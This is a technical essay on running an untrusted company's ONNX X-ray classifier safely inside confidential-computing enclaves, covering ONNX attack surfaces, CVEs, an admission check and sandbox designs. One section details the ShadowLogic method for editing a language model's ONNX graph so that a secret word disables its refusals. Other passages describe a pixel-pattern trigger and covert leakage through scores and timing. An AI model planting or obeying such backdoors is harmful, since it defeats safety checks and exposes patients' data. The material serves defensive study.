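ONNX's standard set has no operator that opens a file, makes a network connection or starts a process. TensorFlow's graphs also consist of named operators, but they can be dangerous because the standard set includes `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. A graph that uses both could copy a folder of X-rays to another place.

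The company could also compile the model into a fast, self-contained program with a tool such as TVM. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis argued against this in *InferONNX* (2025) for cases where the data owner does not trust the model's supplier, because compiled code could carry malicious instructions and leak data through covert channels even inside an enclave. One remedy they describe is to put the compiled program in a sandbox. The other, which they chose, is to have a trusted interpreter read a model in a common format, so that every instruction the processor executes comes from the interpreter. The hospital would be wise to insist on both an interpreter and a sandbox, since interpreters have bugs.

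### The security claim

Write G for the graph, θ for the weights and x for the image. The scores y are then

y = f(x; G, θ)

If every operator comes from the standard set and the runtime implements each one correctly, y depends on nothing else, except in a graph with random-number operators, where it also depends on the numbers drawn. The model therefore cannot read the clock, a file or another patient's image.

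An ONNX model built from standard operators also keeps no data between runs. If a run depends on earlier results, as a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, the model must return those results as outputs and receive them again as inputs. If the X-ray service never feeds outputs back, the scores for the second patient cannot contain anything about the first. A sandbox around an ordinary program gives this assurance only if it wipes the program's memory after every image.

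Information about x can therefore leave only through the scores, the time and memory the calculation uses, or a bug. The claim does not restrict what f computes, so a model could, for example, encode part of the image in the low digits of its scores and still satisfy the claim.

ONNX (2026), the project that maintains the format, claims only that its own software library aims to parse untrusted files, validate models and work out the shapes of their tensors without memory errors. It does not promise protection against files that exhaust the machine's memory or processing time. Its validation tool, the checker, works on a best-effort basis and can pass a model that breaks the specification. Loading a file does not run the checker, so the service has to call it. The project also warns against running untrusted models in its reference implementation, a simple interpreter meant to show what each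 operator should do. These statements do not cover ONNX Runtime, which is separate software with its own flaws.

### How a graph can react to chosen inputs

The standard operators include `If`, `Loop` and `Scan`, as the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of onnx* show. `If` runs one of two smaller graphs depending on a true-or-false value. `Loop` repeats a graph, and the data can determine when it stops. `Scan` applies a graph to each slice of a tensor. A model can therefore behave normally on almost every image and differently on a few that its author chose.

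Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, built such a backdoor into two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They wanted a secret word that would switch off the models' refusals of harmful requests. They left the original weights alone and edited the ONNX graph in these steps:

1. They collected 100 harmless prompts that the models answered and wrote 100 harmful ones that the models refused.
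2. They added outputs throughout the graph so that they could record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces.
3. For each layer l they averaged the activations over each set of prompts, giving b̄ₗ for the harmless set and h̄ₗ for the harmful one, and computed the distance dₗ = ‖b̄ₗ − h̄ₗ‖.
4. They took the layer with the largest distance and formed the vector v = α(b̄ₗ − h̄ₗ)/dₗ, usually with α between 1 and 3. This vector marks the direction that best separates the prompts that the models answer from those they refuse.
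5. They added nodes that look for the secret word. When the word appears, further nodes multiply the output of each normalisation layer by v and subtract the result. Otherwise the output passes through unchanged.

The added nodes also delete the secret word from the prompt and put a marker in the model's key-value cache, the stored results that the model reuses as it generates text. The marker keeps the backdoor active for the rest of the answer.

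On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama. The edits added about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond run. The results show that a few extra nodes can change a model's behaviour on command. They don't show how hard these nodes are to find, because the researchers tried no detection tool. The paper is also unclear about how the condition is hidden, since its introduction describes hiding it in a matrix multiplication, but its method section uses an ordinary `If` node, which a simple search would find.

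Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the complete graph, not only the weights, and comparing the hash with a registry of trusted versions. This works when an outsider has altered a trustworthy original. In the X-ray case, the company may have put the backdoor in the original, and a matching hash would then confirm only that the model is the backdoored version.

Banning `If` would not be enough either, because ordinary arithmetic can do the same job. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the company picks a 3 × 3 pattern with five white pixels and four black ones. A convolution can slide over the image, adding the pixels where the pattern is white and subtracting those where it is black. The sum reaches 5 only on an exact match. The graph then computes

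g = max(0, sum − 4.9)

which is 0.1 for an exact match and 0 for anything that is not very close to one. If the last layer adds 200g to the raw pneumonia score, a match adds 20, which is enough to push the final score almost to 1. This trigger is made of a convolution and a few other operators found in any image classifier.

The company does not choose the hospital's images, so it would need a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner or the anatomy of a particular person. The second kind of trigger has a precedent in work by Ring and Divyanshu (2025), cited by Schulz and colleagues, in which a backdoored graph made a person-identification network fail to recognise one specific individual.

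### Operators that run other people's code

Developers can add their own operators to ONNX Runtime. The runtime's *Custom operators* page describes them as compiled code, which can be stored in a shared library (a file of machine code that a running program loads). The program that starts the runtime must register the library, so an ONNX file cannot add a custom operator by itself. But once the hospital and the company agree to a library, its operators can do anything the process can do. One documented example wraps a second full runtime, Intel's OpenVINO, in a single node and stores an entire model in OpenVINO's format in that node's settings, so a checker that looked only at the ONNX graph would find just one node.

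An older ONNX Runtime feature, the Python Operator, could run any Python code from within a node, but *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* marks it as deprecated and no longer supported.

The extension operators for remote services are a more direct threat to the hospital. ONNX Runtime's *Azure Execution Provider (Preview)* documents a feature that calls a model on another computer. In its example, a node named `OpenAIAudioToText` sends an audio recording to a web address and returns the transcript. The address is one of the node's settings, so whoever writes the graph decides where the data go. A company could use such a node to send X-rays to its own server while another branch of the graph computed the usual scores.

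Such a node works only if the host program registers the extensions library and lists the Azure provider when it opens the model. A program can easily list the provider by accident, because the standard Python package has included it since version 1.16 and many programs enable every available provider. The hospital should therefore check both settings in the public code. A sandbox without network access would stop the request even if both settings were wrong.

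The runtime itself can use the network. According to the release notes in *pypi onnxruntime 1.29.0*, developers can build ONNX Runtime for Linux with telemetry (automatic usage reports) from version 1.29. The enclave's copy should be built without telemetry. Setting the variable `ORT_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` before start-up is a second safeguard.

### Files outside the model

When the runtime loads external data, it opens the path named in the ONNX file and treats the contents as weights. If it does not check the path, a malicious model can point it to a file that doesn't contain weights. On a confidential container, that could be an X-ray in a decrypted folder or a key that a helper left on disk. The attacker would still need a way to get the stolen bytes out, because they first become a tensor inside the model. But the scores could then depend on files that the hospital never submitted, and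 the formula y = f(x; G, θ) would no longer hold.

The first widely reported flaw of this kind dates from 2022. OSV's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023) gives the example path `../../../etc/passwd`, where each `..` moves up one folder until the path leaves the model's directory. ONNX 1.13.0 fixed the flaw, but not permanently. Snyk's *onnx vulnerabilities* lists further traversal flaws, which the project fixed in versions 1.16.0, 1.16.2 and 1.17.0 in 2024.

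In 2026 researchers found ways around the repaired checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describe attacks with symbolic links, small files that redirect a program to another file. The path stays inside the model's folder, but the link leads outside it. Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in onnx* (2026) describes the same attack with a hard link, a second name for an existing file. A program that checks only for symbolic links treats a hard link as an ordinary file. Both attacks require the attacker to place a link beside the model, so they matter most when the company ships a folder or an archive instead of a single file.

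Corgea's *ONNX* explains how a crafted file could specify a nine-petabyte tensor and crash the loader when it tried to reserve the memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-49114 Detail* records that, when the library saved a model, an attacker with access to the output folder could plant a link and redirect what was written. An inference service has no reason to save models, so this second flaw matters more to the company's developers than to the hospital.

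ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the library's current defences. The library resolves the whole file path before checking that it lies inside the model's folder, rejects symbolic and hard links, and on recent Linux systems has the operating system enforce the folder boundary while opening the file. It also compares the length stated in the model with the file's real size before reading any data.

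ONNX Runtime has separate loading code, which needed separate repairs. Aikido (2026) reported that versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0, most of them released in 2025, accepted absolute paths and `..` sequences. Version 1.24.1 fixed this in February 2026, but two gaps remained:

- **Models loaded from memory.** When a program passed the runtime a block of bytes instead of a file name, and set no folder for external data, the runtime did not properly check for `..`. SemanticDiff's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes*, a copy of the change on a code-review site, shows the repair. Careful enclave software is especially likely to load models this way. Li and colleagues' loader, for instance, works from bytes in memory.
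- **Sparse tensors.** These save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. The runtime read their external files without checking the path until May 2026, as SemanticDiff's *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* records.

The service can remove most of this risk by refusing any model that refers to external data, since an X-ray classifier fits easily in one file.

### Memory errors in the runtime

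A memory error can make the claim false even without an external file. Each standard operator has an implementation, called a kernel, usually written in C++. If a kernel doesn't check an index, a graph can make it read or write memory that belongs to something else.

A flaw in the operator `ArrayFeatureExtractor`, which picks elements from a tensor by position, shows how this could affect the hospital. ONNX Runtime did not reject negative positions, so a model could read element −10 and get whatever lay in memory before the tensor. The report on SemanticDiff includes a short working example. The runtime now returns an error for such positions. The leaked data came from the heap, where a program keeps its working data. In a service that handles one patient after another, it might have included part of the previous patient's image, so a model that is supposed to keep nothing between runs could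 have recovered it while scoring the next patient.

Errors that write outside a tensor are worse, because an attacker can sometimes use them to take control of the whole process. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running models on its graphics processors. TensorRT copied data from an ONNX file into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length, so a crafted file could run code in the process that opened it. A researcher reported the flaw in April, and NVIDIA's fix was available when the advisory came out in August. According to the advisory, the attack requires the victim to open a malicious file, but a service that accepts the company's models routinely opens files the company sends.

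ONNX Runtime's 2026 release notes list many fixes of this type. *pypi onnxruntime 1.24.3* lists fixes for faulty memory access in operators that gather, resize and crop tensors. *pypi onnxruntime 1.25.0* lists further fixes in the padding operator and in a step that rearranges the graph before running it. *pypi onnxruntime 1.26.0* lists about a dozen more, in decision trees, recurrent networks and the attention operators that language models use. A language model compiled the 1.26.0 notes from the project's change history.

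So many repairs suggest that people are examining the code closely, which is good, but publishing them also creates a risk for the hospital. The company learns from attestation exactly which version of the runtime the enclave uses, and it can learn from each published repair what was wrong with earlier versions. A malicious company could wait for a repair and send a new model that exploits the flaw before the hospital has approved the update.

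The runtime's correctness also depends on its optimiser, which merges and reorders operators to make a graph faster. Schulz and colleagues cite tests by Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) on more than 500 models, in which about 9.2% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model. Nearly 30% of the image classifiers and similar networks had a different accuracy after optimisation. These are mistakes rather than attacks, but they mean that the graph that runs may differ from the one that was checked. The company can optimise its model before sending it, and the service can then switch the optimiser off.

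### ONNX in an enclave: BlindAI, InferONNX and a Python service

BlindAI, an open-source system from the firm Mithril Security, ran ONNX models in Intel SGX enclaves several years ago. One demonstration analyzed chest X-rays. Huynh explains in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust* that the firm chose Tract, a small runtime, instead of ONNX Runtime. Tract is written in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors of the kind just described, and it has less code for outsiders to review. The demonstration models returned results in under a second on a server processor. The security firm Quarkslab later audited the system.

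InferONNX also uses Tract, in a runtime of about 46 megabytes. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis were mainly trying to solve a memory problem. Their older SGX processor gives an enclave about 100 usable megabytes, and anything beyond that has to move in and out encrypted. With the full model already in memory, their largest network took 3.65 times as long inside the enclave as outside.

They therefore cut the graph into pieces. Their tool walks backwards from the last operator, adds up the operators' estimated memory, and starts a new piece whenever the total would exceed the limit. An operator that needs an unusually large amount of memory gets its own piece. The enclave then loads, decrypts and runs the pieces in order. Compared with loading the whole model from disk, this barely sped up the smallest models, but it made inference 1.46 times as fast for DenseNet121, which needed 31 pieces, and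 about four times as fast for the largest network, which needed 77.

Steiakakis and Vasiliadis took the opposite approach and put a complete Python installation in an SGX enclave. ONNX Runtime executes the models, and Occlum, a small operating system inside the enclave, handles Python's system requests. The package takes up 250 to 300 megabytes, compared with more than 800 with PyTorch. Model files stay encrypted on disk, and the service checks each one against a stored SHA-256 hash before loading it. It also checks the number of dimensions, shape and data type of every input.

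The researchers measured the time from a client's request to the reply on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700 processor, using one thread and one image at a time. They ran each test 25 times, discarded the first five runs and took the median of the rest. The paper mentions 13 models but gives results for only ten. Six of those ten appear here, with times in seconds.

| Model | In memory, no enclave | In memory, enclave | Added time | From disk, no enclave | From disk, enclave |
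|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.076 | 0.089 | 17% | 0.073 | 0.192 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0% | 0.084 | 1.145 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.225 | 0.587 | 161% | 0.279 | 5.477 |
| DenseNet | 0.230 | 0.370 | 61% | 0.215 | 2.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.283 | 0.551 | 95% | 0.321 | 8.142 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 0.994 | 1.958 | 97% | 0.905 | 25.412 |

The slowdown does not rise steadily with model size, although the paper's summary contrasts 17% for small models with 97% for the largest. Running time more than doubled for three models of modest size, Inception-V3, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-Lite4. Loading from disk adds far more overhead, since the enclave has to read, decrypt and verify the whole model before it can start. For ResNet-50, the time went from 0.32 to 8.1 seconds. A hospital would load the model once each morning and keep it in memory, so patients would rarely wait for it to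 load.

For comparison, the researchers ran a Rust service based on BlindAI on the same machine. With the largest model, the enclave added 265% to the Rust service's running time, and the service took 4.8 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the Python version. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Python's stack reuses memory in a way that suits SGX better. This SGX processor's small memory causes much of the slowdown in both services. Confidential virtual machines do not have the same limit, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much one would slow the X-ray service.

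The paper's security argument has less support than its timings. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis list models designed to steal data as a threat, and they argue that ONNX removes the risk of arbitrary code execution because it treats a model as data. But their experiments measure only speed, and they did not send the service a malicious model. A file of pure data can still sometimes run code through flaws like the one in TensorRT. They leave automatic checking of ONNX graphs to future work.

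### An admission check for the X-ray model

After the public code decrypts the company's file, it can refuse to run the file unless the file meets rules that both sides agreed on beforehand. The sketch below shows the main rules for a classifier built like DenseNet121, a common choice for chest X-rays. `require` stops the program if a condition is false, and `SIMPLE` covers numbers, short text and lists of numbers.

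```
ALLOWED = {"Conv", "BatchNormalization", "Relu", "MaxPool",
           "AveragePool", "GlobalAveragePool", "Concat",
           "Flatten", "Gemm", "Sigmoid"}

def admit(data):                        # the decrypted file, as bytes
    require(len(data) <= 40_000_000)
    m = onnx.load_model_from_string(data)
    require(not m.functions)
    require(not m.graph.sparse_initializer)
    for t in m.graph.initializer:
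        require(t.data_location == DEFAULT and not t.external_data)
    for n in m.graph.node:
        require(n.domain in ("", "ai.onnx") and n.op_type in ALLOWED)
        require(all(a.type in SIMPLE for a in n.attribute))
    require(shape(m.graph.input) == [1, 1, 224, 224])
    require(shape(m.graph.output) == [1, 14])
    onnx.checker.check_model(m, full_check=True)
    return data                         # run exactly these bytes
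```

**Operators.** The service lists the operators it allows, because a list of forbidden ones would be out of date with each new release. The list excludes `If`, `Loop` and `Scan`, random number operators, and any operator from outside the core set. The last exclusion matters because ONNX Runtime includes some unofficial operators that work without registration. The rule on settings stops a node from carrying a hidden graph or tensor. The hospital can also have ONNX Runtime built with only these ten kernels, so a flaw in any other kernel doesn't matter.

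With these operators and a fixed input size, the size of every intermediate tensor is known before the first image arrives, so the service can count the multiplications in advance. A first layer that applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and produces a 112 × 112 result needs 112 × 112 × 64 × 49 multiplications, or about 39 million. DenseNet121 needs roughly three billion, so a limit of four billion would admit it and refuse a model that does much more work than its stated job requires. The number of multiplications is the same for every image, which removes the simplest way for a model to signal through its running time.

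The check rejects models with external data or sparse tensors and accepts only the standard `.onnx` format. This excludes ONNX Runtime's own format, `.ort`, whose loader needed repairs in 2026 against malformed files (SemanticDiff, *Harden ORT FlatBuffer model loader against malformed buffers*). The ban on other operators also excludes `EPContext` nodes, which hold precompiled models for particular hardware and can refer to external files.

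**Size.** Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis list DenseNet121 at 31.2 megabytes, so a 40-megabyte limit would fit it comfortably. A dishonest company could use any spare room to store features for recognising particular patients. The service should also limit memory and stop any run that takes too long.

The checking code has to read a hostile file and can have flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) records a memory error in the part of the ONNX library that works out tensor shapes, which `full_check` uses. The check should therefore run in the same kind of sandbox as the model, with no patient data present. It should report only whether it accepted the file, since detailed errors could reveal the model's structure to the hospital or the operator.

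A model containing the 3 × 3 trigger described earlier would pass this check, because the trigger needs only listed operators and adds just a few dozen numbers to the weights.

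## Isolating the model process inside the enclave

The admission check limits the X-ray model to ten arithmetic operators, but it relies on the runtime to execute only those operators. If a crafted file exploits a memory error in the runtime, the processor starts executing the attacker's instructions, which the operator list doesn't restrict. The attacker can then use everything the runtime could use, which might include a network connection, the previous patient's image or the hospital's decryption key.

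The company may also deliberately supply ordinary code. X-rays need cropping and rescaling before they go into the model, and the company might consider its method for this a trade secret. Chen and colleagues face the same problem in training, where the model owner's Python code is as confidential as the model. A confidential container alone does not solve the problem, because its execution policy restricts only the host.

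Even public code sometimes needs to be confined. Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential AI service Continuum, considers it impractical to review inference programs such as vLLM and NVIDIA Triton regularly or to include them in attestation, because they change so often.

The second barrier therefore treats the process that handles the image as hostile, whatever file it loaded, and limits what that process can reach.

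### Restrictions on the model process

In the X-ray service, the public code could start a separate process for each image, roughly like this:

```
for image in queue:
    p = start("score",
              account  = unprivileged,
              network  = one link, to this program,
              files    = read-only runtime and model, empty scratch folder,
              sharing  = no memory, queues or pipes in common,
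              syscalls = short list)
    send(p, image)
    scores = receive(p, exactly 56 bytes, within 2 seconds)
    kill(p)
    delete(scratch folder)
```

Fifty-six bytes can hold fourteen 32-bit numbers. The keys stay with the public code, so the model process receives a decrypted model and one decrypted image, but no keys to decrypt the other files.

The unprivileged account is the most important restriction, because a Linux process with administrator rights could undo the others or read the public code's memory. In CITADEL++, the public code itself runs in a privileged container, which security guides usually discourage. Chen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because anyone can inspect the code and no other container runs in the same virtual machine. Still, an attacker who broke into the public code would control the whole enclave.

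The next three restrictions use Linux namespaces, which give a process a private view of part of the system. A separate network namespace lets the model process reach only the program that launched it, so it cannot send an X-ray to the company's server or use the attestation helper to fetch the keys again.

CITADEL++ gives each process a private copy of the folder structure and replaces the writable folders, such as `/tmp` and `/home`, with clean ones. The model code therefore cannot overwrite the public code or leave a file for a later process. If the service also hides the folder of decrypted X-rays, a malicious path in an ONNX file cannot lead to any useful data.

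A third namespace restricts communication between processes. Without it, the process scoring one patient could write part of the image to shared memory, and another process could read it.

A process in all these namespaces can still make system calls, of which Linux has several hundred. Each call runs kernel code, and a flaw in that code could let the process escape. The public code can use seccomp, a Linux feature, to limit the process to a short list of calls. A classifier that has already loaded its model needs little more than calls for reading, writing, managing memory, coordinating threads and exiting. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) discusses the weakness of a filter in the kernel, since an attacker who takes over the kernel also takes over the filter. The description of CITADEL++'s sandbox does not list a system-call filter, so the hospital should ask for one.

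Starting a new process for each image prevents a hijacked runtime from accumulating data across patients. A runtime that stayed alive all week could collect features from hundreds of patients and release them gradually. If the service kills the process after each image, the process can reveal information only about that image.

Finally, a proxy checks everything that passes through the one remaining link. In Lokam's clean-room design, the proxy is Envoy with rules in Open Policy Agent. It can restrict a message's destination, length and format. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues criticise Azure's version because its rules apply only to web (HTTP) messages and because it separates components with containers, which they consider a weak boundary. They add that once data enter an Azure clean room, all its components can apparently read them. This hardly matters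 with a single model, but in a chain like Lokam's loan application, a statement analyser could read credit records it doesn't need.

### Why a process-sized enclave is a poor place for a sandbox

These restrictions need a trusted kernel to enforce them, but an SGX enclave does not contain one, and the operator controls the host's operating system. All code inside the enclave runs at the processor's lowest privilege level, so the public code cannot use a higher privilege level to restrict the model code. According to Chen and colleagues, any code added at runtime shares the trusted code's memory and privilege. Hostile code could, for example, overwrite the function that checks the scores. The measurement would not change, because the hardware took it before the hostile code was loaded.

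SGX is also less convenient. Shanker (2025) reports in *Protecting Deep Learning Models on Cloud Platforms with Trusted Execution Environments* that programs need adapting before they run in SGX.

A confidential virtual machine runs its own guest kernel, which attestation can cover. This kernel confines the model with ordinary accounts, memory protection and namespaces, while the hardware protects the whole virtual machine from the host. The virtual machine can also use a confidential graphics processor. However, both owners have to trust the guest kernel, which has millions of lines of code if it is Linux.

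### Ryoan: one input, then a reset

Hunt and colleagues had no confidential virtual machines when they built Ryoan in 2016. They used a laptop with the first SGX processor they could buy, and used Native Client, Google's sandbox for compiled programs, in place of the missing kernel protection.

Before a program runs, Native Client's verifier translates its machine code back into individual instructions. It accepts the program only if every memory access stays within the program's own region and every jump lands on code the verifier has checked. Ryoan also forbids programs from using SGX instructions or creating new code while they run. The second rule excludes runtimes that compile parts of a model as they go.

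Each confined program, which the researchers call a module, follows a strict routine:

1. The module loads its data and prepares itself. It may use files and the network, because it has not yet seen any of the user's data.
2. The module reports that it is ready, and Ryoan saves a copy of its writable memory.
3. Ryoan reads the entire input before passing any of it on. From then on, the module cannot make system calls to the host, and its files exist only in the enclave's memory.
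4. When the module finishes, Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length that depends only on the length of the input.
5. Ryoan restores the saved memory, which erases everything the module learned.

The fixed length matters because the host can see the size of an encrypted message. If answers could be short or long, a malicious module could use the length to leak one bit to an accomplice at the operator without breaking the encryption.

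A module could also signal through its running time. Hunt and colleagues proposed processing every input in the same fixed time but left the implementation to future work. They also suggested rounding the time up to one of a few permitted values. With eight values, a module can signal at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per input. If it could process the same input repeatedly, it could send different bits each time. To stop the host from replaying an old request, Ryoan resets all its connections whenever one breaks.

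Ryoan also handles chains of modules from different firms by attaching tags to data. In one example, the genetic-testing firm 23andMe turns a customer's records into numerical features and sends them to a classifier run by Amazon. The data carry both the customer's tag and 23andMe's. A module can remove only its own firm's tag, and Ryoan confines any module that holds another party's tag. Amazon therefore cannot reveal the customer's records or 23andMe's method of choosing features. The answer returns to the customer only after a second 23andMe module checks it.

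The cost depends mainly on how much work each input involves.

| Test | Input | Slowdown compared with ordinary Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Email filtering | 250 emails | 48% |
| Translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Health prediction | 20,000 small records | 419% |

A health record took about a millisecond to process, so resetting the module took up a large share of the time. An image took about two seconds, and the reset added only 3%. The image test is the best guide to the X-ray service, although a modern classifier would finish an image much faster.

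Resetting is still much faster than restarting. The virus scanner in the email test needed about 24 seconds to load its database and 0.124 seconds to scan an email, while a reset took less than 0.01 seconds. A user can save more time by letting a module process several inputs before each reset, but Hunt and colleagues warn that an email filter could then find a password in one message and leak it slowly while handling the others.

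These timings are partly simulated because Ryoan needs features from the second version of SGX, which no one could buy in 2016. The researchers inserted delays to represent those features. If the new instructions had been about ten times as slow as assumed, the four tests would have taken a further 4% to 25% longer.

Ryoan's main idea is to reset the module after each input, which suits X-ray scoring well. Its protection against a hostile operator is less complete, because a module could still signal through its use of the processor's cache or the pattern of memory pages it uses, and Ryoan's threat model excludes both. Ryoan also keeps everything in memory, since even reading a file during the job could signal to the host. Lee and colleagues designed IOValve for larger jobs, which have to keep reading and writing as they run.

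### CITADEL++: confining model code in a confidential virtual machine

CITADEL++ applies the Linux restrictions described above to code that only the model owner has read. It splits this code into two parts. The data-handling part runs in an enclave with one data owner's records and calculates gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. The model-updating part runs in another enclave and combines the gradients from all the data owners. The sandbox lets the data-handling code send data only to the public code.

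There the public code disguises the gradients. It first limits the size of each record's contribution to a bound C. It then adds a random mask mᵢ to the gradient from data owner i, and the masks satisfy

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ = ξ, where ξ is drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

Each masked gradient looks random alone. When the model owner adds them all together, the masks cancel except for the noise ξ, which limits what the total reveals about any one person. The settings σ and C determine the amount of noise. The protection holds even if the model owner conspires with all but one of the data owners.

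An inference service can use the same kind of sandbox, which forces everything through one exit where public code controls what leaves. It can't also copy the noise, because noise strong enough to hide a patient's image would make that patient's scores useless.

Chen and colleagues measured the time for each round of training with and without the sandbox. With 64 records at a time, the sandbox added the following:

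| Model | Task | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | Handwritten digits | 44.3% |
| Six-layer convolutional network | Small colour photographs | 8.8% |
| Twelve-layer transformer (RoBERTa-base) | News articles | 3.6% |

Larger models spend more time on calculation, so the fixed overhead is a smaller share of their running time. Larger batches increase the percentage of added time because the process has more gradients to send back. For the convolutional network, the added time rose from 8.8% with batches of 64 records to 11.5% with 256 and 18.0% with 1,024.

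These percentages are only a rough guide to X-ray scoring. The X-ray process returns fourteen numbers, whereas a gradient has one for every weight, roughly eight million for DenseNet121. But scoring one image takes much less work than a round of training, so the time spent starting a process would be more noticeable.

Two of the researchers' optimisations would reduce the start-up delay. The researchers keep a pool of sandboxed processes ready, and they load a dummy model into each one in advance so that Python has already run the slow set-up code. The X-ray service could load the real model instead, because the model's weights do not change between patients. Each process would then be ready to score one image and exit.

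CITADEL++ also works with a confidential graphics processor. With the sandbox still in place, an NVIDIA H100 cut data-handling time by 93.9% for the transformer processing 128 records at a time.

Chen and colleagues give a reasoned argument that the sandbox is secure, but their experiments measure accuracy and speed and do not include a malicious model trying to escape. Their threat model also excludes covert channels, side channels and physical attacks, so their results provide little evidence about the case where a company has an accomplice at the operator.

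### Putting more software between the model and the kernel

In CITADEL++, untrusted code makes system calls directly to the guest kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat every restriction. Continuum places gVisor, an open-source program, between the code and the kernel. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so the confined code rarely reaches the real kernel. According to Edgeless Systems, the inference code can communicate only with the GPU and a proxy that encrypts everything leaving the sandbox.

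This arrangement lets the firm update its inference software without a new review, but it protects only confidentiality. If attestation does not cover the inference code, a user cannot tell whether that code computes the right answer. A chatbot's user may accept this, but a hospital needs to know that the approved X-ray model produced the scores, so it should require attestation for the runtime as well.

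Thijsman and colleagues' 2cVM instead uses WebAssembly, a portable code format. A WebAssembly program can use only the files, clocks or connections that its host program gives it. In 2cVM, each party's code runs as a separate component inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. A manifest lists the components, the permitted links between them and who may receive the results. The virtual machine includes the manifest in its attestation evidence and does not allow changes afterwards, whereas parties in an Azure clean room can vote to change its rules.

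In tests, programs that read memory in order ran with almost no slowdown, and programs that jump around in it took about twice as long. WebAssembly caused most of the slowdown, and turning on the hardware's memory protection added little. Neural networks mostly read their weights in order, so they may slow down little. However, the X-ray service would need an ONNX runtime compiled to WebAssembly.

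### Privilege levels inside the virtual machine

The processor can also enforce privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's design, describes four levels, numbered from 0 (the highest) to 3. The hardware keeps a table of what each level may do with each page of memory. At first only level 0 has access, but it can grant rights to the lower levels one page at a time. A small monitor at level 0 can therefore hold keys that the guest kernel cannot read, even if an attacker takes over the kernel.

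Several recent systems build on this feature. *PS-UIE* (2026) puts a security service at level 0 to enforce the integrity of ordinary programs. This would help the hospital detect tampering with the public code. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses the levels to create SGX-style enclaves within a larger virtual machine.

An inner enclave does not necessarily sandbox the program inside it, however. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to two earlier systems, Veil and NestedSGX. Both prevent the guest kernel from reading a program's memory, but the program can still send data out through system calls. They would protect the company's model from other software in the virtual machine, but not the hospital's images from the model.

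Cabin, by Mei and colleagues, uses the levels in the opposite direction, moving the untrusted program to a lower level and putting a small proxy kernel between it and the guest operating system. The guest operating system remains trusted. Cabin added about 5% to the running time on average in tests with Nbench, a general set of processor benchmarks, and the WolfSSL encryption library.

Using the levels also requires the operator's help, because the hypervisor has to support switching between them and some cloud companies already run their own software at the top level. Zhang and colleagues avoided this dependence on the operator by building Erebor with features that the guest controls. It runs on Intel TDX and needs no changes to the host.

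Erebor splits the kernel's privileges between the guest kernel and a small monitor. The guest kernel still handles most tasks, but only the monitor can change the page tables, which determine what software can access which memory. The monitor relies partly on an Intel feature that assigns each page of kernel memory one of sixteen keys and lets each processor core turn access to the pages with a given key on or off.

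The hospital's encrypted connection would end in Erebor's monitor, which would put the image directly into the sandbox. From then on, the model process could not make system calls, and a library inside the sandbox would supply its files, memory and threads instead. When a hardware interrupt stopped the process, the monitor would hide its registers before the guest kernel took over. Neither the kernel nor the company's program would have an ordinary way to get the image out.

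In tests that included language-model inference, programs took 4.5% to 13.2% longer to run in Erebor's sandboxes than in an unmodified TDX virtual machine. Several sandboxes can share one read-only copy of a large file, such as a model's weights, which helped cut memory use by up to 89.1% compared with giving each sandbox its own copy. Erebor does not support graphics processors or address timing channels.

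### Tyche: one monitor beneath everything

The company could instead run its model in a separate enclave and let the hospital's enclave send it images. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that each enclave can verify the other and keep its own memory private, but the hospital's enclave cannot stop the company's enclave from passing on the images it receives.

They also object to stacking existing tools. A designer could both confine the model and hide it from the hospital by putting an inner enclave inside gVisor inside a confidential virtual machine. The hospital would then have to verify every layer, including the monitor that creates the inner enclave, since that monitor could let the model bypass gVisor. Some tools cannot be combined at all because they need the same privilege level.

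Tyche replaces the stack with a single monitor that runs beneath all other software, including the operator's hypervisor. The monitor divides the machine into security domains, and each domain can create smaller ones from its own share. A domain can *alias* a region of memory, which lets its child use the region too, or *carve* the region out, which gives it to the child and removes the parent's access. In the X-ray case, this would work as follows:

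1. The operator's hypervisor carves out memory for the hospital's virtual machine and keeps a shared region for encrypted network traffic.
2. The hospital's virtual machine carves out part of its memory for the company's runtime and aliases a small region for passing images and scores.
3. The hospital's virtual machine seals the runtime's domain, which fixes its settings. Under those settings, the domain cannot gain access to anything else.
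4. The company checks an attestation report showing that only the runtime can read its private memory, then supplies the model.
5. The hospital checks that the runtime shares memory only with the hospital's virtual machine, then sends an image.

The hospital cannot read the model, and the runtime can reach the network only through the hospital's software. In CITADEL++, by contrast, the public code and guest kernel can read both owners' secrets, so both owners must examine that software.

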